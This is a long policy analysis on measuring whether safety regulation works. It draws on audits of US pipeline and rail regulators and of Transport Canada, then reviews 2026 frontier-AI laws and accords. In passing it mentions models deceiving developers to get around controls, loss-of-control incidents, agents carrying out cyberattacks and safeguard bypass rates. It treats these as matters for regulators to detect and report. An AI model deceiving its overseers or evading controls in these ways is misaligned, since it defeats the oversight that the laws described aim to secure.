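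GAO accepted this for some of the requirements but not all. The duty to inspect pipelines after natural disasters, for instance, had applied since July 2020. Oil & Gas Journal's *PHMSA needs to develop 2019 Final Rule performance measures* (2021), an adaptation of the audit report, lists figures that PHMSA could have used immediately because operators already reported them, including the number of dangerous conditions they found and the number of repairs they made. PHMSA had meanwhile added 59 questions about the rule to the list of more than 5,000 that its inspectors use, so it was ready to check whether operators obeyed the rule but not whether the rule worked.

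PHMSA described accidents that harm people or the environment as relatively rare, though it did not give this as its reason for having no measures. Deaths were too rare to use as a measure, since accidents on hazardous-liquid pipelines killed eight people in the ten years to 2020. Ruptures, which tend to do more damage than leaks, were more common, at about 2 percent of accidents. That is roughly eight a year if there were about 400 accidents a year. By the test described earlier, a regulator that knew this rate well could detect a halving with two and a half years of data.

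The accident data also show why a regulator should choose its baseline in advance. Operators reported 344 accidents in 2011, 460 in 2015 and 330 in 2020, so the 2020 count was 28 percent lower than in 2015 but only 4 percent lower than in 2011. The rule can have caused little of either fall, because its earliest duties took effect only a few months before the end of 2020.

Comparing accidents before and after the rule could also understate the value of the practices the rule requires. All 11 operators were already following at least one of them, and eight were already inspecting pipelines outside the most sensitive areas. PHMSA could learn more by comparing operators that had to change their practices with those that did not.

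PHMSA's parent department agreed with the recommendation, and in 2024 GAO recorded that PHMSA had implemented it. PHMSA had set two targets. The first was to reduce deaths caused by releases of hazardous materials from pipelines and other surface transport from 25 in 2019 to 21 by 2024. The second was for every operator to comply with the rule.

Neither target is a good test of the rule. Hazardous-liquid pipelines killed fewer than one person a year on average, so total deaths could easily rise or fall by four for reasons unrelated to those pipelines. The compliance target could not show whether the rule did any good, even if every operator followed it.

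PHMSA's plan to evaluate the rule after collecting five years of data is more useful. At the old rate of eight ruptures a year, PHMSA would expect 40 in that time, which is enough to detect a halving but far short of the 140 needed to detect a 20 percent fall. GAO closed its recommendation because PHMSA now had a way to judge the rule, although nobody yet knew whether the rule had reduced accidents.

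PHMSA had some experience choosing measures. In 2017, it worked with two industry associations and a safety group to develop performance measures for pipelines carrying oil and fuel, according to its *Pipeline Industry Performance* (2021). Such measures can show whether the industry is getting safer, but a regulator still has to connect them to a particular rule to know whether that rule helped.

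A separate audit, GAO's *Gas Pipeline Safety*, examined the potential impact radius, which is a pipeline operator's own estimate of how far from the pipe an explosion could do serious harm. After an accident, PHMSA does not collect detailed data comparing the actual damage with the operator's estimate. GAO warned that this could make it harder to tell whether the method is accurate. If an operator had calculated a radius of 200 metres and a fire destroyed houses 300 metres away, the regulator would want to know whether other operators' estimates were also too low. Comparing an AI developer's tested bypass rate with its record of real bypasses, as suggested earlier, would likewise help a regulator judge whether the developer's testing method is accurate.

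### What railroad inspections achieved

In January 2005, a freight train hit a parked train in Graniteville, South Carolina, releasing hazardous material. Nine people died and 292 were injured. After this and other serious accidents, a Senate committee asked GAO to examine the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the railroad regulator. For GAO's *Rail Safety* (2007), auditors reviewed FRA's plans and ten years of its inspection data, and interviewed officials, railroads and unions.

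Unlike PHMSA, the FRA had goals for reducing accidents, with separate measures for those caused by human error, track defects and faulty equipment. It also counted its inspections. In 2005, federal and state inspectors carried out about 63,000 inspections and found about 293,000 defects, although the FRA's inspectors could observe only about 0.2 percent of railroad operations.

The FRA expected its inspections to prevent accidents by making railroads fix problems and comply with the rules. It did not measure these direct results, which GAO calls "intermediate outcomes". The FRA therefore could not tell whether its inspections had contributed to any fall in accidents. If accidents did not fall, it could not tell whether railroads were ignoring the inspectors or the inspectors were looking for the wrong problems.

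The number of defects was a poor substitute. Almost half the defects concerned locomotives, freight cars and similar equipment, where detailed standards make defects easy to find. But human error and bad track were the main causes of 72 percent of accidents. An inspector who wanted to report as many defects as possible would have spent more time on equipment and less on human error and track.

FRA officials gave several reasons for not measuring the direct results:

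- Inspectors went where they expected to find problems, so the share of equipment with defects did not show how well railroads complied overall.
- The agency could not claim sole credit for a fall in accidents, because railroads' own investments also mattered.
- It kept its accident, inspection and enforcement records in separate databases.

The first reason is sound, but a regulator can address it by choosing some of the places it inspects at random. The second reason actually supports measuring direct results. By revisiting damaged track, a regulator can find out whether the railroad repaired it, even if nobody knows how many derailments the repair prevented.

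GAO pointed out that other transport regulators had found such measures. The truck regulator tracked how many companies did better at a follow-up inspection, and PHMSA tracked how much pipeline operators' risk programmes improved from one inspection to the next. The truck measure probably overstates the regulator's effect, because companies inspected after unusually bad results tend to do better the second time anyway.

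The FRA agreed in April 2007 to develop measures of its direct results. By 2010 it had dropped the plan and asked GAO to close the recommendation as not implemented, citing a tight budget and more urgent duties under a 2008 law. A shortage of travel funds, for example, limited inspectors' ability to go back and check whether railroads had fixed the problems.

This was an understandable choice for an agency with too little money, but it left the agency unable to tell whether its inspections were working. An AI regulator could easily face the same choice between reviewing a new model and checking whether a developer had fixed the problems in an old one. Congress could prevent this by setting aside part of the regulator's budget for follow-up.

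GAO had also recommended that the FRA evaluate its enforcement programme. The FRA mostly enforces its rules through fines, which made up 8,612 of its 9,023 enforcement actions between January 2005 and July 2006. In 2009 an outside firm, the Ventura Group, reviewed the fines. It concluded from improved accident rates that the FRA's safety programme as a whole, including the fines, was highly effective, but it could not measure the effect of individual fines.

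GAO counted this recommendation as implemented because it had asked for an evaluation and the FRA had arranged one. But the evaluation did not show that the fines worked, because its main evidence was the fall in accidents, and FRA officials had told GAO they could not take sole credit for that fall.

### The audits of tired train crews

A later audit of the FRA examined a process much closer to regulator review. Passenger railroads must use a computer model to estimate how tired their work schedules will make train crews. If the fatigue risk exceeds a set threshold, the railroad must plan how to reduce it. The FRA must approve the schedules and plans, then audit them every two years.

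The Department of Transportation inspector general's *FRA Lacks Written Procedures and Formal Planning for Oversight of Railroad Hours* (2024) found that the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) had approved the schedules that railroads submitted in 2012 but had not carried out the required audits since. The FRA therefore could not know whether railroads were managing the risk.

Two specialists were responsible for fatigue management across the whole industry, and a third for the legal limits on working hours. The third read all the complaints and reports about excessive hours but did not write down the trends he noticed, so the FRA could have lost that knowledge if he had left. The FRA's published enforcement reports for 2020 to 2022 also gave the wrong number of violations for 52 percent of the closed cases about working hours.

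The FRA had also missed a good opportunity to find out whether a safety law worked. In 2013 it published a study of how tired railroad workers had been before Congress changed the limits on their working hours in 2008. The study could have served as a baseline, but the FRA had not repeated it after the change and told the auditors that it had no plans to.

The best evidence on the new limits came from an earlier GAO study, which found in 2011 that workers at the largest freight railroads were spending about 29 percent less time working at a high risk of fatigue. This was a real intermediate outcome, although GAO calculated it by running work schedules through a fatigue model.

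However, the rate of accidents caused by human factors rose 57 percent over the next decade, from 0.91 per million train miles in 2012 to 1.43 in 2022. This does not show that the law failed, because human factors include much besides fatigue, and the largest railroads cut their train crews by nearly 27 percent between 2011 and 2021. But the missing audits mattered because a regulator could not rely on the 2011 result to judge how tired crews were ten years later.

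The FRA accepted all 19 of the inspector general's recommendations and gave dates for carrying them out. All were still open when the report came out in March 2024.

### Canada's railways and their safety systems

Canadian railways have had to run safety management systems since 2001. Each railway writes its own, including its safety targets and its process for assessing risks. The arrangement resembles a law that requires AI developers to write and follow safety frameworks, so Transport Canada's experience as the regulator is especially relevant.

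In July 2013, an unattended train carrying crude oil rolled into the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic and derailed, causing fires and explosions that killed 47 people. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *TSB Recommendation R14-05* (2014) explains that the railway had a safety management system but had implemented it poorly. Transport Canada audited the railway too rarely and too narrowly to discover how weak the system was. The board, which investigates accidents, recommended that Transport Canada audit railways in enough depth to confirm that their systems were effective. Transport Canada promised to do so.

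The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Follow-up Audit on Rail Safety* (2021) examined whether Transport Canada had followed the advice auditors gave in 2013, when they criticised its oversight of railways. The auditors studied the files of 66 inspections and 24 audits of safety management systems, all of which had found problems.

Transport Canada had clearly improved in some ways. It now directed 72 percent of its inspections at the places it considered riskiest, up from 40 percent three years earlier. It had also confirmed that railways fixed the problems in 61 of the 66 inspection files, and the other five involved minor matters such as trimming shrubs near crossings.

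But Transport Canada's audits still checked only whether the railways' systems complied with the regulations, not whether they made the railways safer. A railway that faithfully followed its process for assessing risks could have passed even if that process consistently underestimated the danger of runaway trains. Reports over the previous 14 years had repeatedly recommended that Transport Canada assess whether the systems worked. The audits were also inconsistent, since auditors had used the standard checklist in only 6 of the 24.

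Transport Canada could not show that its own work had improved safety. Senior managers received reports on the number of inspections but not on their results. The department published accident and death rates, which also depend on railways and on the local authorities that maintain the roads at crossings. The auditors accepted that new technology and other factors make the effect of oversight hard to isolate, but considered it crucial to try.

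Transport Canada avoided the FRA's problem with targeted inspections by carrying out 15 percent of its inspections at random to measure how well railways complied in general. That was about 6,000 of its 40,530 inspections in the 2019–20 fiscal year, which is plenty for estimating a national compliance rate. The department had also developed indicators of compliance in the riskiest areas, but it did not consistently measure its performance against them.

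Transport Canada also had trouble with the data that railways supplied. Some reports came late or were incomplete, and railways interpreted some indicators differently. The auditors partly blamed the department for not explaining in enough detail what it wanted.

Transport Canada agreed with all the recommendations and set dates for acting on them. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts asked the department for a report on new performance indicators by October 2021 and one on railways' compliance by February 2022.

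Transport Canada then began to audit whether the safety systems worked. Its first two such audits examined how two national railways dealt with trains that had gone further than permitted. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's record of the responses, Transport Canada found that the companies were not evaluating whether their procedures were effective and had not developed criteria for doing so. Two audits are a small sample, but they suggest that a company left to choose its own metrics may choose none that measure whether its safety procedures work.

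In 2022 Transport Canada introduced indicators for judging how effective each part of a safety management system is. The Railway Association of Canada complained that the department had written them without consulting the industry, and Transport Canada revised them in 2024 after taking comments. Under the proposal for AI, companies would submit their own indicators first, and the regulator would write indicators only for companies that failed to produce acceptable ones.

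Some railways were audited several times a year and also objected that they had no time to see whether one set of corrections worked before the next audit began. This is a fair point, and agreeing on how long to evaluate each correction would have helped. By February 2026, the association was complaining that the audits focused on administrative problems and did little for safety.

The Transportation Safety Board was also dissatisfied, but for a different reason. In March 2026 it rated Transport Canada's response to the board's 2014 recommendation "Unsatisfactory" because its investigators were still finding ineffective safety systems and Transport Canada had not shown how its planned new methods would measurably improve safety. The Safety Mag's *Transportation Safety Board flags 78 outstanding recommendations* reports that the board reviewed eight rail recommendations in 2025–26 and closed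 none of them.

Transport Canada maintains that it has implemented all the Auditor General's recommendations from 2021. Its position and the board's can both be correct, because a regulator can satisfy an auditor by creating indicators and starting to use them, but the board wanted confirmation that the railways' systems were effective.

### Whether following the advice prevents accidents

Auditors compare a regulator with good management practice, but they seldom find out whether regulators that adopt it have fewer accidents. For example, by July 2025, agencies had fully implemented 51 of GAO's 53 recommendations to them on the 2010 results law. GAO credits this work with clearer goals and greater use of data in decisions, but these are improvements in management that may or may not have led to better results for the public.

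The audits also don't show how common these failings are. The Senate asked for the 2007 audit because it was worried about railroad accidents, and Canada's auditors returned to a regulator they had already criticised. Auditors who picked regulators at random might find fewer problems.

Transport Canada's *Evaluation of Rail Safety Oversight Activities* (2022), done in response to the 2021 audit, is a rare attempt to measure what a regulator's work achieved. The evaluators interviewed 58 people, studied seven years of track inspections, and compared regulatory changes with the number of accidents and less serious incidents.

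Inspections aimed at risky places seemed to find more serious violations than random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The average risk score for track inspections rose from 2016 to 2018 and then fell until 2021, but the period was too short to establish a trend. From 2015, incidents decreased as the regulations used more compulsory words such as "must" and "shall". Accidents also fell, but the decline was not statistically related to the wording.

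The link between wording and incidents is weak evidence that regulation works. Any two things that change steadily over the same years will be correlated, whether or not one causes the other. The interviews suggested that oversight improves compliance and therefore safety, but some interviewees worked for the department. The evaluators recommended that the department first define "oversight effectiveness", which it had not yet done.

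The auditors also looked at rail regulators in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. All tracked accidents, injuries and deaths, but none had managed to calculate how much of any improvement was due to its own oversight.

The rarity of accidents cannot be the whole explanation. Canada had 1,245 rail accidents in 2019. If accidents happened independently, chance alone would usually change the total by only about 3 percent from year to year, so a fall of 10 percent would stand out clearly, but its cause would be hard to work out.

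Among the cases in these audits, Canada also comes closest to one where the regulator took the advice and later safety data are available. According to the Railway Association, the accident rate for freight railways fell by 16 percent between 2015 and 2024. The period began with stricter rules on safety management systems and included the first audits of whether those systems worked.

But the railways also invested $35.5 billion over that time, and stronger requirements for brakes and tank cars took effect. The effectiveness audits started only in 2022, so they cannot explain the earlier part of the improvement. The association denies that audits make railways safer and mainly credits the companies and practical rule changes. It has an obvious interest in being audited less, but Transport Canada lacks the evidence to prove it wrong.

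A regulator could collect such evidence if it planned to from the start. Transport Canada aims to audit every railway at least once every five years. If it chose at random which railways to audit first, it could compare their accident rates with those of railways it had not yet audited. Investment and new technology would affect both groups, so a lasting difference between them would probably be due to the audits. The comparison would be rough, because a few large railways carry most of the traffic, but it would be far better evidence than the national accident rate.

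There are too few frontier AI developers for a regulator to learn much by randomly choosing which companies to review intensively. It could instead randomly choose half of each company's safeguards for intensive review, and later compare how often attackers got past the reviewed and unreviewed ones. This would give it some evidence of whether its reviews were worth the effort.

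## What AI laws and accords require in 2026

Legislators writing a new AI law can decide how they will find out whether it works. By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had passed laws covering frontier developers, but none contains all four parts of the proposal. The EU comes closest because companies that sign its code of practice must justify their own criteria for acceptable risk, and a regulator can check those criteria.

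| Regime | Outcome goal | Evaluation timeframe | Official review of the firm's metrics | Required link from metrics to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No. It defines catastrophic risk but sets no limit on it | No. State agencies report every year, but not on whether the law works | No. The state can penalise false statements and broken commitments | No. Companies only describe their thresholds |
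| New York, RAISE Act | No | No. A new office reports every year | Not required | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No | No. Auditors examine companies every year, but nobody has to examine the law | No. Private auditors check compliance | No |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Partly. Risk must be "acceptable", as each company defines it | Partly. The Commission must review the Act by August 2029, but has no target to judge it by | Yes, if the AI Office chooses | Yes, for companies that sign the code |
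| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | No | Partly. The state looks at the metrics that certain auditors propose to use | No |

### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025. Most of its requirements apply to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators in those assessments.

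SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
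- evade the control of its developer or user

This definition would be a good start for an outcome goal because it specifies which events count. The goal would also need to limit how likely those events may be, and SB 53 sets no such limit. A developer that estimated the chance at 1 percent a year could publish that figure and release the model without breaking SB 53, as long as its own framework allowed the release. The definition also applies to each incident separately, so a thousand separate break-ins that each caused $10 million of damage would not count, even though the total would be $10 billion.

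A framework must describe the company's thresholds, how test results lead to safeguards, and how the company reviews before release whether those safeguards are adequate. A company can describe all of this without justifying it. For example, it could write that it adds safeguards once a model scores 50 percent on a biology test, but not explain why the danger begins at 50 percent rather than 30.

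Developers also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The office does not have to judge whether the assessments are sound. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The state can therefore enforce honesty, one of the three things a regulator would check under the proposal, but it has no comparable power over metrics that are honestly reported but irrelevant.

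### What counts as an incident

Under SB 53, companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most types of incident are reportable only if someone has already been harmed. For example, a theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

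Most of these incidents would belong in the top tier of the refinery industry's indicators, which contains the rarest events and the least useful ones for judging a rule within a few years. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, could fall outside the definition. By contrast, companies that sign the EU's code must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a theft of model weights, within five days even if nobody is hurt.

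From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual anonymised summary of the reports. The Department of Technology will recommend whether to update the definitions that determine which models and companies SB 53 covers. The summaries and recommendations could help the legislature revise the law, but neither agency has to find out whether the published frameworks have made catastrophes less likely.

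### New York and the "unreasonable risk" standard

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it closely follows SB 53, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and publish a yearly report. This office could become something like the regulator in the proposal, since it will specialise in frontier AI and can compare companies. But the law does not require the office to decide whether companies' thresholds are adequate.

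The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further by prohibiting developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. This was a qualitative outcome goal that applied directly to each company, but the later amendments removed it.

California considered a similar prohibition in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that the bill would apply stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in high-risk settings. If either prohibition had survived, Americans for Responsible Innovation would have had little basis for claiming that no law requires developers to address the risks adequately.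 A court would still have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant, and it would probably have done so after a disaster.

### The audits in Illinois

*Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, in July 2026. The law largely copies California's framework requirements but adds a yearly audit by an independent third party from 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it.

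According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, the auditors must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. They must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority. The developer must give the auditors any material they reasonably need. State officials can read the full report, and the public gets a high-level summary.

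These audits test whether a company complies with the law, which includes following its own framework, but not whether the framework is good enough. Suppose a company promises in its framework that no more than 15 percent of serious attempts at misuse will get past the safeguards, and its tests show 12 percent. The company has kept its promise, but in the worked example used earlier, that rate would mean 20 × 0.12 × 0.02 = 0.048 disasters a year from misuse, or about one every 21 years. An auditor asked to judge whether the framework is good enough would have to decide whether that risk was acceptable, which is difficult if the state has never set a goal.

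Compliance audits are still useful. An auditor with access to traffic records might have noticed that Anthropic's filters were not running on its contractors' chats. But audits could also encourage companies to write vague frameworks, since a company that promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards" almost certainly cannot fail an audit, unlike one that promises a bypass rate below 15 percent.

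California nearly required similar audits. According to the committee's analysis, one version of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year and send the results to the attorney general, but the final law left this out. The audits would have tested only whether a developer complied with its own safety protocol.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules on general-purpose AI to models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Roughly, a systemic risk is one that is specific to the most capable models, could spread widely, and could significantly affect the EU's market, public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition is much broader than California's and sets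 no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

Companies must evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to do this. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show that it complies in some other way. Most leading Western developers signed the chapter on safety and security, though Meta refused.

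A company that signs this chapter defines measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. If tiers are unsuitable for a risk, the company can use other criteria. It must explain how it uses the tiers or criteria to decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. It must also justify why this method ensures that the risks are acceptable. The company promises not to proceed with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable.

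This is the only one of these regimes that requires a company to give reasons linking its metrics to a level of risk. However, the company also chooses what level is acceptable. One company could accept a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe, another could insist on 1 in a million, and a third could avoid giving a number. All three could carefully argue that they had met their own standard.

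When a company releases a model, it also sends the AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. These conditions are especially useful to a reviewer. If a company wrote that its case depended on a bypass rate below 5 percent, and outside testers later measured a rate of 20 percent, the AI Office would have a clear reason to ask for a new assessment.

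If the AI Office's own evaluation of a model raises serious and substantiated concerns about systemic risk, the Commission can require further safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office can therefore reject a company's reasoning in practice, but companies do not need it to approve their frameworks before they release a model. The Office receives the documents and decides which to follow up on, so the quality of the review will depend heavily on its staff and priorities.

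The code requires a company to assess for itself, at least once a year, whether its framework is still appropriate for the risks and whether it has followed the framework. Outside evaluators help test models, with some exceptions, but this is not an independent audit of the whole framework.

The Act already requires the AI Office to aim for codes with specific objectives and, where appropriate, key performance indicators, and to have signatories report their results against them. The safety chapter contains no such numerical indicators. The AI Office could therefore press for an outcome goal in a revised code without a new law.

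The Commission must report on its review of the Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. At the pace Epoch AI measured in 2026, the leading model would change about 30 times between reviews. The Commission also has no target for catastrophic risk to judge the Act against, so it could reasonably cite the number of frameworks it had received as a success without knowing whether they had prevented any harm.

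### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about the people who audit AI companies. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, the laws aim to prevent companies from being solely responsible for evaluating their own technology. But neither law requires a company to have an audit.

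AB 1405 covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. From 2029, only auditors on a state register may offer or conduct these audits. According to CalMatters' legislative tracker page *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not accept a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if a financial or other interest would be likely to impair their independence. Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct to the state, which can remove the auditor from the register.

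A summary from Mondaq (2026) adds that auditors may not review their own earlier work and must keep their reports for at least ten years. In each report, they must state whether the company followed its internal safety standards, what problems they found and how the company should fix them, so the audit is again mainly a test of compliance.

SB 813 creates a higher grade of auditor, the independent verification organization. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines it as an auditor that the state's Government Operations Agency has recognised for its expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. Such an organization can assess the danger a system poses as well as the company's compliance. In principle, it could tell a company that a bypass rate of 12 percent was too high even though the framework allowed 15.

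Applicants have to tell the agency which benchmarks, metrics and methods they intend to use. The state will therefore see the auditor's metrics, but not the developer's, before anyone relies on them. SB 813 sets no level of risk that the metrics should help to achieve. It also requires expertise only in assessing systems "in operation", so it is unclear how much the state will consider an applicant's ability to assess models still in training.

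A verifier may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, if the payment does not depend on the result. It must otherwise be independent of the company, and each year it reports to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

### Why the audits are voluntary

SB 813 expressly does not require an audit to develop or operate an AI system in California, partly for practical reasons. Several business groups argued in a letter opposing AB 1405 that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and lacked comprehensive standards or rules for auditors' conduct. The Assembly committee identified several bills whose audit requirements had failed or were still pending, and concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules about who could conduct audits and how.

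Setting up the auditing profession first is sensible, because a company gains little from an audit by somebody who does not understand its models. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the laws were a first step towards future audit requirements. Illinois instead requires audits by a fixed date and expects auditors to be ready by then. This creates demand for auditors, but the first audits may be poor if too few auditors are qualified.

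The final law also gives companies less reason to volunteer than earlier drafts did. In 2025, one version of SB 813 would have given a developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage if an approved body had certified the model. A later version replaced this defence with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. Legislators had removed the presumption as well by January 2026.

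Under the final text of SB 813, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also hurt a company, for instance if the company ignored the auditor's warning about the weakness that caused the harm. Failing to meet a standard under SB 813 does not by itself make a company liable.

Courts have had little opportunity to apply this clause. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by the company's agents, but the state had not yet published its criteria for verifiers.

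### The outcome standards that SB 813 lost

Earlier drafts of SB 813 were much closer to the proposal. As of January 2026, the bill would have created a state commission to choose the verifiers. Before choosing a verifier, the commission would have determined whether the verifier's plan "ensures acceptable mitigation of risk", according to the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026).

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves the text of these drafts. For each risk it wanted to cover, a verifier would have had to submit:

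- a definition of the acceptable level of risk
- measurable metrics for determining whether that level "produces beneficial outcomes"
- target levels for the metrics, with the data behind them
- a method for checking whether the models it had verified continued to meet them

For example, a verifier specialising in cyberattacks might have proposed a limit of ten successful break-ins a year per million users of a model, and explained how it would count them. The commission could have refused to appoint a verifier whose plan was too weak, but it could not have rewritten the plan. An appointment would have lasted three years, but the commission could have ended it sooner if a verified model caused a material harm of the kind the verifier was supposed to cover.

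This draft contained an outcome goal, official review of metrics and something close to a causal link. It differed from the proposal mainly in that each verifier would have defined acceptable risk for itself. Developers could therefore have chosen between competing verifiers with strict or lenient definitions, and the commission would have had to keep out the lenient ones.

In June, the sponsors gave the commission the job of setting standards. A minimum standard would have checked whether a system complied with state law. A voluntary advanced standard would have recognised systems that went well beyond the law's requirements and achieved "demonstrable outcomes" for safety. The commission would also have needed criteria for judging whether the level of risk was appropriate, given the likelihood and severity of possible harms. The draft no longer required target levels, but it let the commission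 run pilot programmes to test whether its standards were effective.

Before the Senate's final vote on 30 August, legislators removed the commission, both standards, the criterion for an appropriate level of risk, the pilot programmes and the word "outcomes" from the bill. The agency now has to set criteria for recognising a good verifier, but it doesn't have to set any for whether a model is safe.

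The documents do not establish why. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that seven commissioners could not be expert in every industry that uses AI, and that it was unclear whether their standards would be advisory or binding. These are good objections to a small commission with vague powers, but they are less persuasive against stating an outcome, because the legislature could have stated one itself and left the technical standards to a larger body.

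### The objection that state laws fragment standards

Xinhua reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both California laws. It argued that California was creating its own AI auditing system while national and international standards were still developing, which could fragment the rules. TechNet, another industry group, made a similar argument in the committee's analysis. It pointed to separate proposals in Ohio and Connecticut and warned that developers could face technically incompatible sets of "best practices".

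The final version of SB 813 partly addresses this. The agency must follow existing auditing standards where practicable, and must accept audits done for substantially similar requirements if those audits also meet California's requirements. A company would still need to compare the two sets of requirements and fill any gaps. For now, the burden on developers is small because they do not need an audit.

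The objection would be stronger if states prescribed metrics. If one state counted a partial answer to a harmful request as a successful jailbreak and another did not, a company would have to score every test twice, and the public would see two figures for the same model. Different deadlines are easier to manage, since a company that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline.

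Different outcome goals would also be fairly easy to combine if they covered the same harms. If one state set a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 and another set 1 in 10,000, a company could meet both by meeting the stricter one. A single national goal would still be better for frontier AI, because a model released in one state is normally available in all states. OpenAI supported both California laws and called for mandatory national requirements on the same day.

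### What the governor's order changed

On 18 September, nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up their implementation. The agency must now publish its criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027 instead of 1 January 2028. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that it must also complete key work on the register of auditors by 1 December 2027, more than a year earlier than originally required. The ban on unregistered audits still begins in 2029. All of these dates are for setting up the system, and none is for judging whether audits make AI safer.

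The order also asked a group of experts to consider stronger rules. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists the main ideas, including placing verifiers inside AI companies to check their frameworks and risk assessments, and requiring an emergency shutdown mechanism. The experts would also consider adding loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack to the events companies must report. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that the order did not itself require a shutdown mechanism.

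Newsom published the group's recommendations on 18 November. Under them, the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that companies would have 48 hours to report critical incidents, and that the state might assign evaluations to auditors itself. The recommendations have no legal force of their own, but from 7 December legislators could introduce bills to carry them out.

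### Federal action and the White House accord

In November, Newsom still presented California's rules as a response to the lack of federal ones. In Congress, the discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, released in June 2026, would go further than the Illinois audits. It would require large developers to hire a licensed verifier twice a year to assess both their compliance and the adequacy of their frameworks.

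The federal government has intervened in model releases without a general AI law. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Trump administration in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. The group calls this a de facto licensing scheme. Such a scheme can stop a dangerous release quickly, but without published criteria, a company cannot know what evidence would get a model released.

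On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on AI safety. The Associated Press reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. These are ways to manage risk, and they do not define how much risk is acceptable. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company would not break any law by appointing a lenient auditor or by ceasing to use one.

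## The argument for the proposal, premise by premise

No government has adopted all four parts of the proposal, so the case for it rests on reasoning and on evidence from other industries. The argument has five premises:

1. Regulators cannot yet write good detailed safety rules for frontier AI.
2. If companies choose both their safety measures and the metrics for judging them, and there is no public goal, nobody can say whether the measures are enough.
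3. Some metrics track the goal well enough to guide decisions.
4. A regulator, or private bodies it supervises, can judge those metrics at an acceptable cost.
5. Setting a goal and reviewing companies' metrics would work better than the alternatives.

The conclusion is that a regulator should set an outcome goal and a date for judging progress, let developers propose metrics, and review both the metrics and the reasoning that links them to the goal.

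### Can regulators write detailed rules?

Even a rule based on the amount of computing used to train a model is hard to write well. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research had found models above this threshold especially likely to be dangerous. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by reasoning for longer before giving them. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold. It is also hard to decide which operations to count, such as those from a training run that failed and had to restart. A regulator would find it harder still to specify a good test of whether a model helps with biological weapons.

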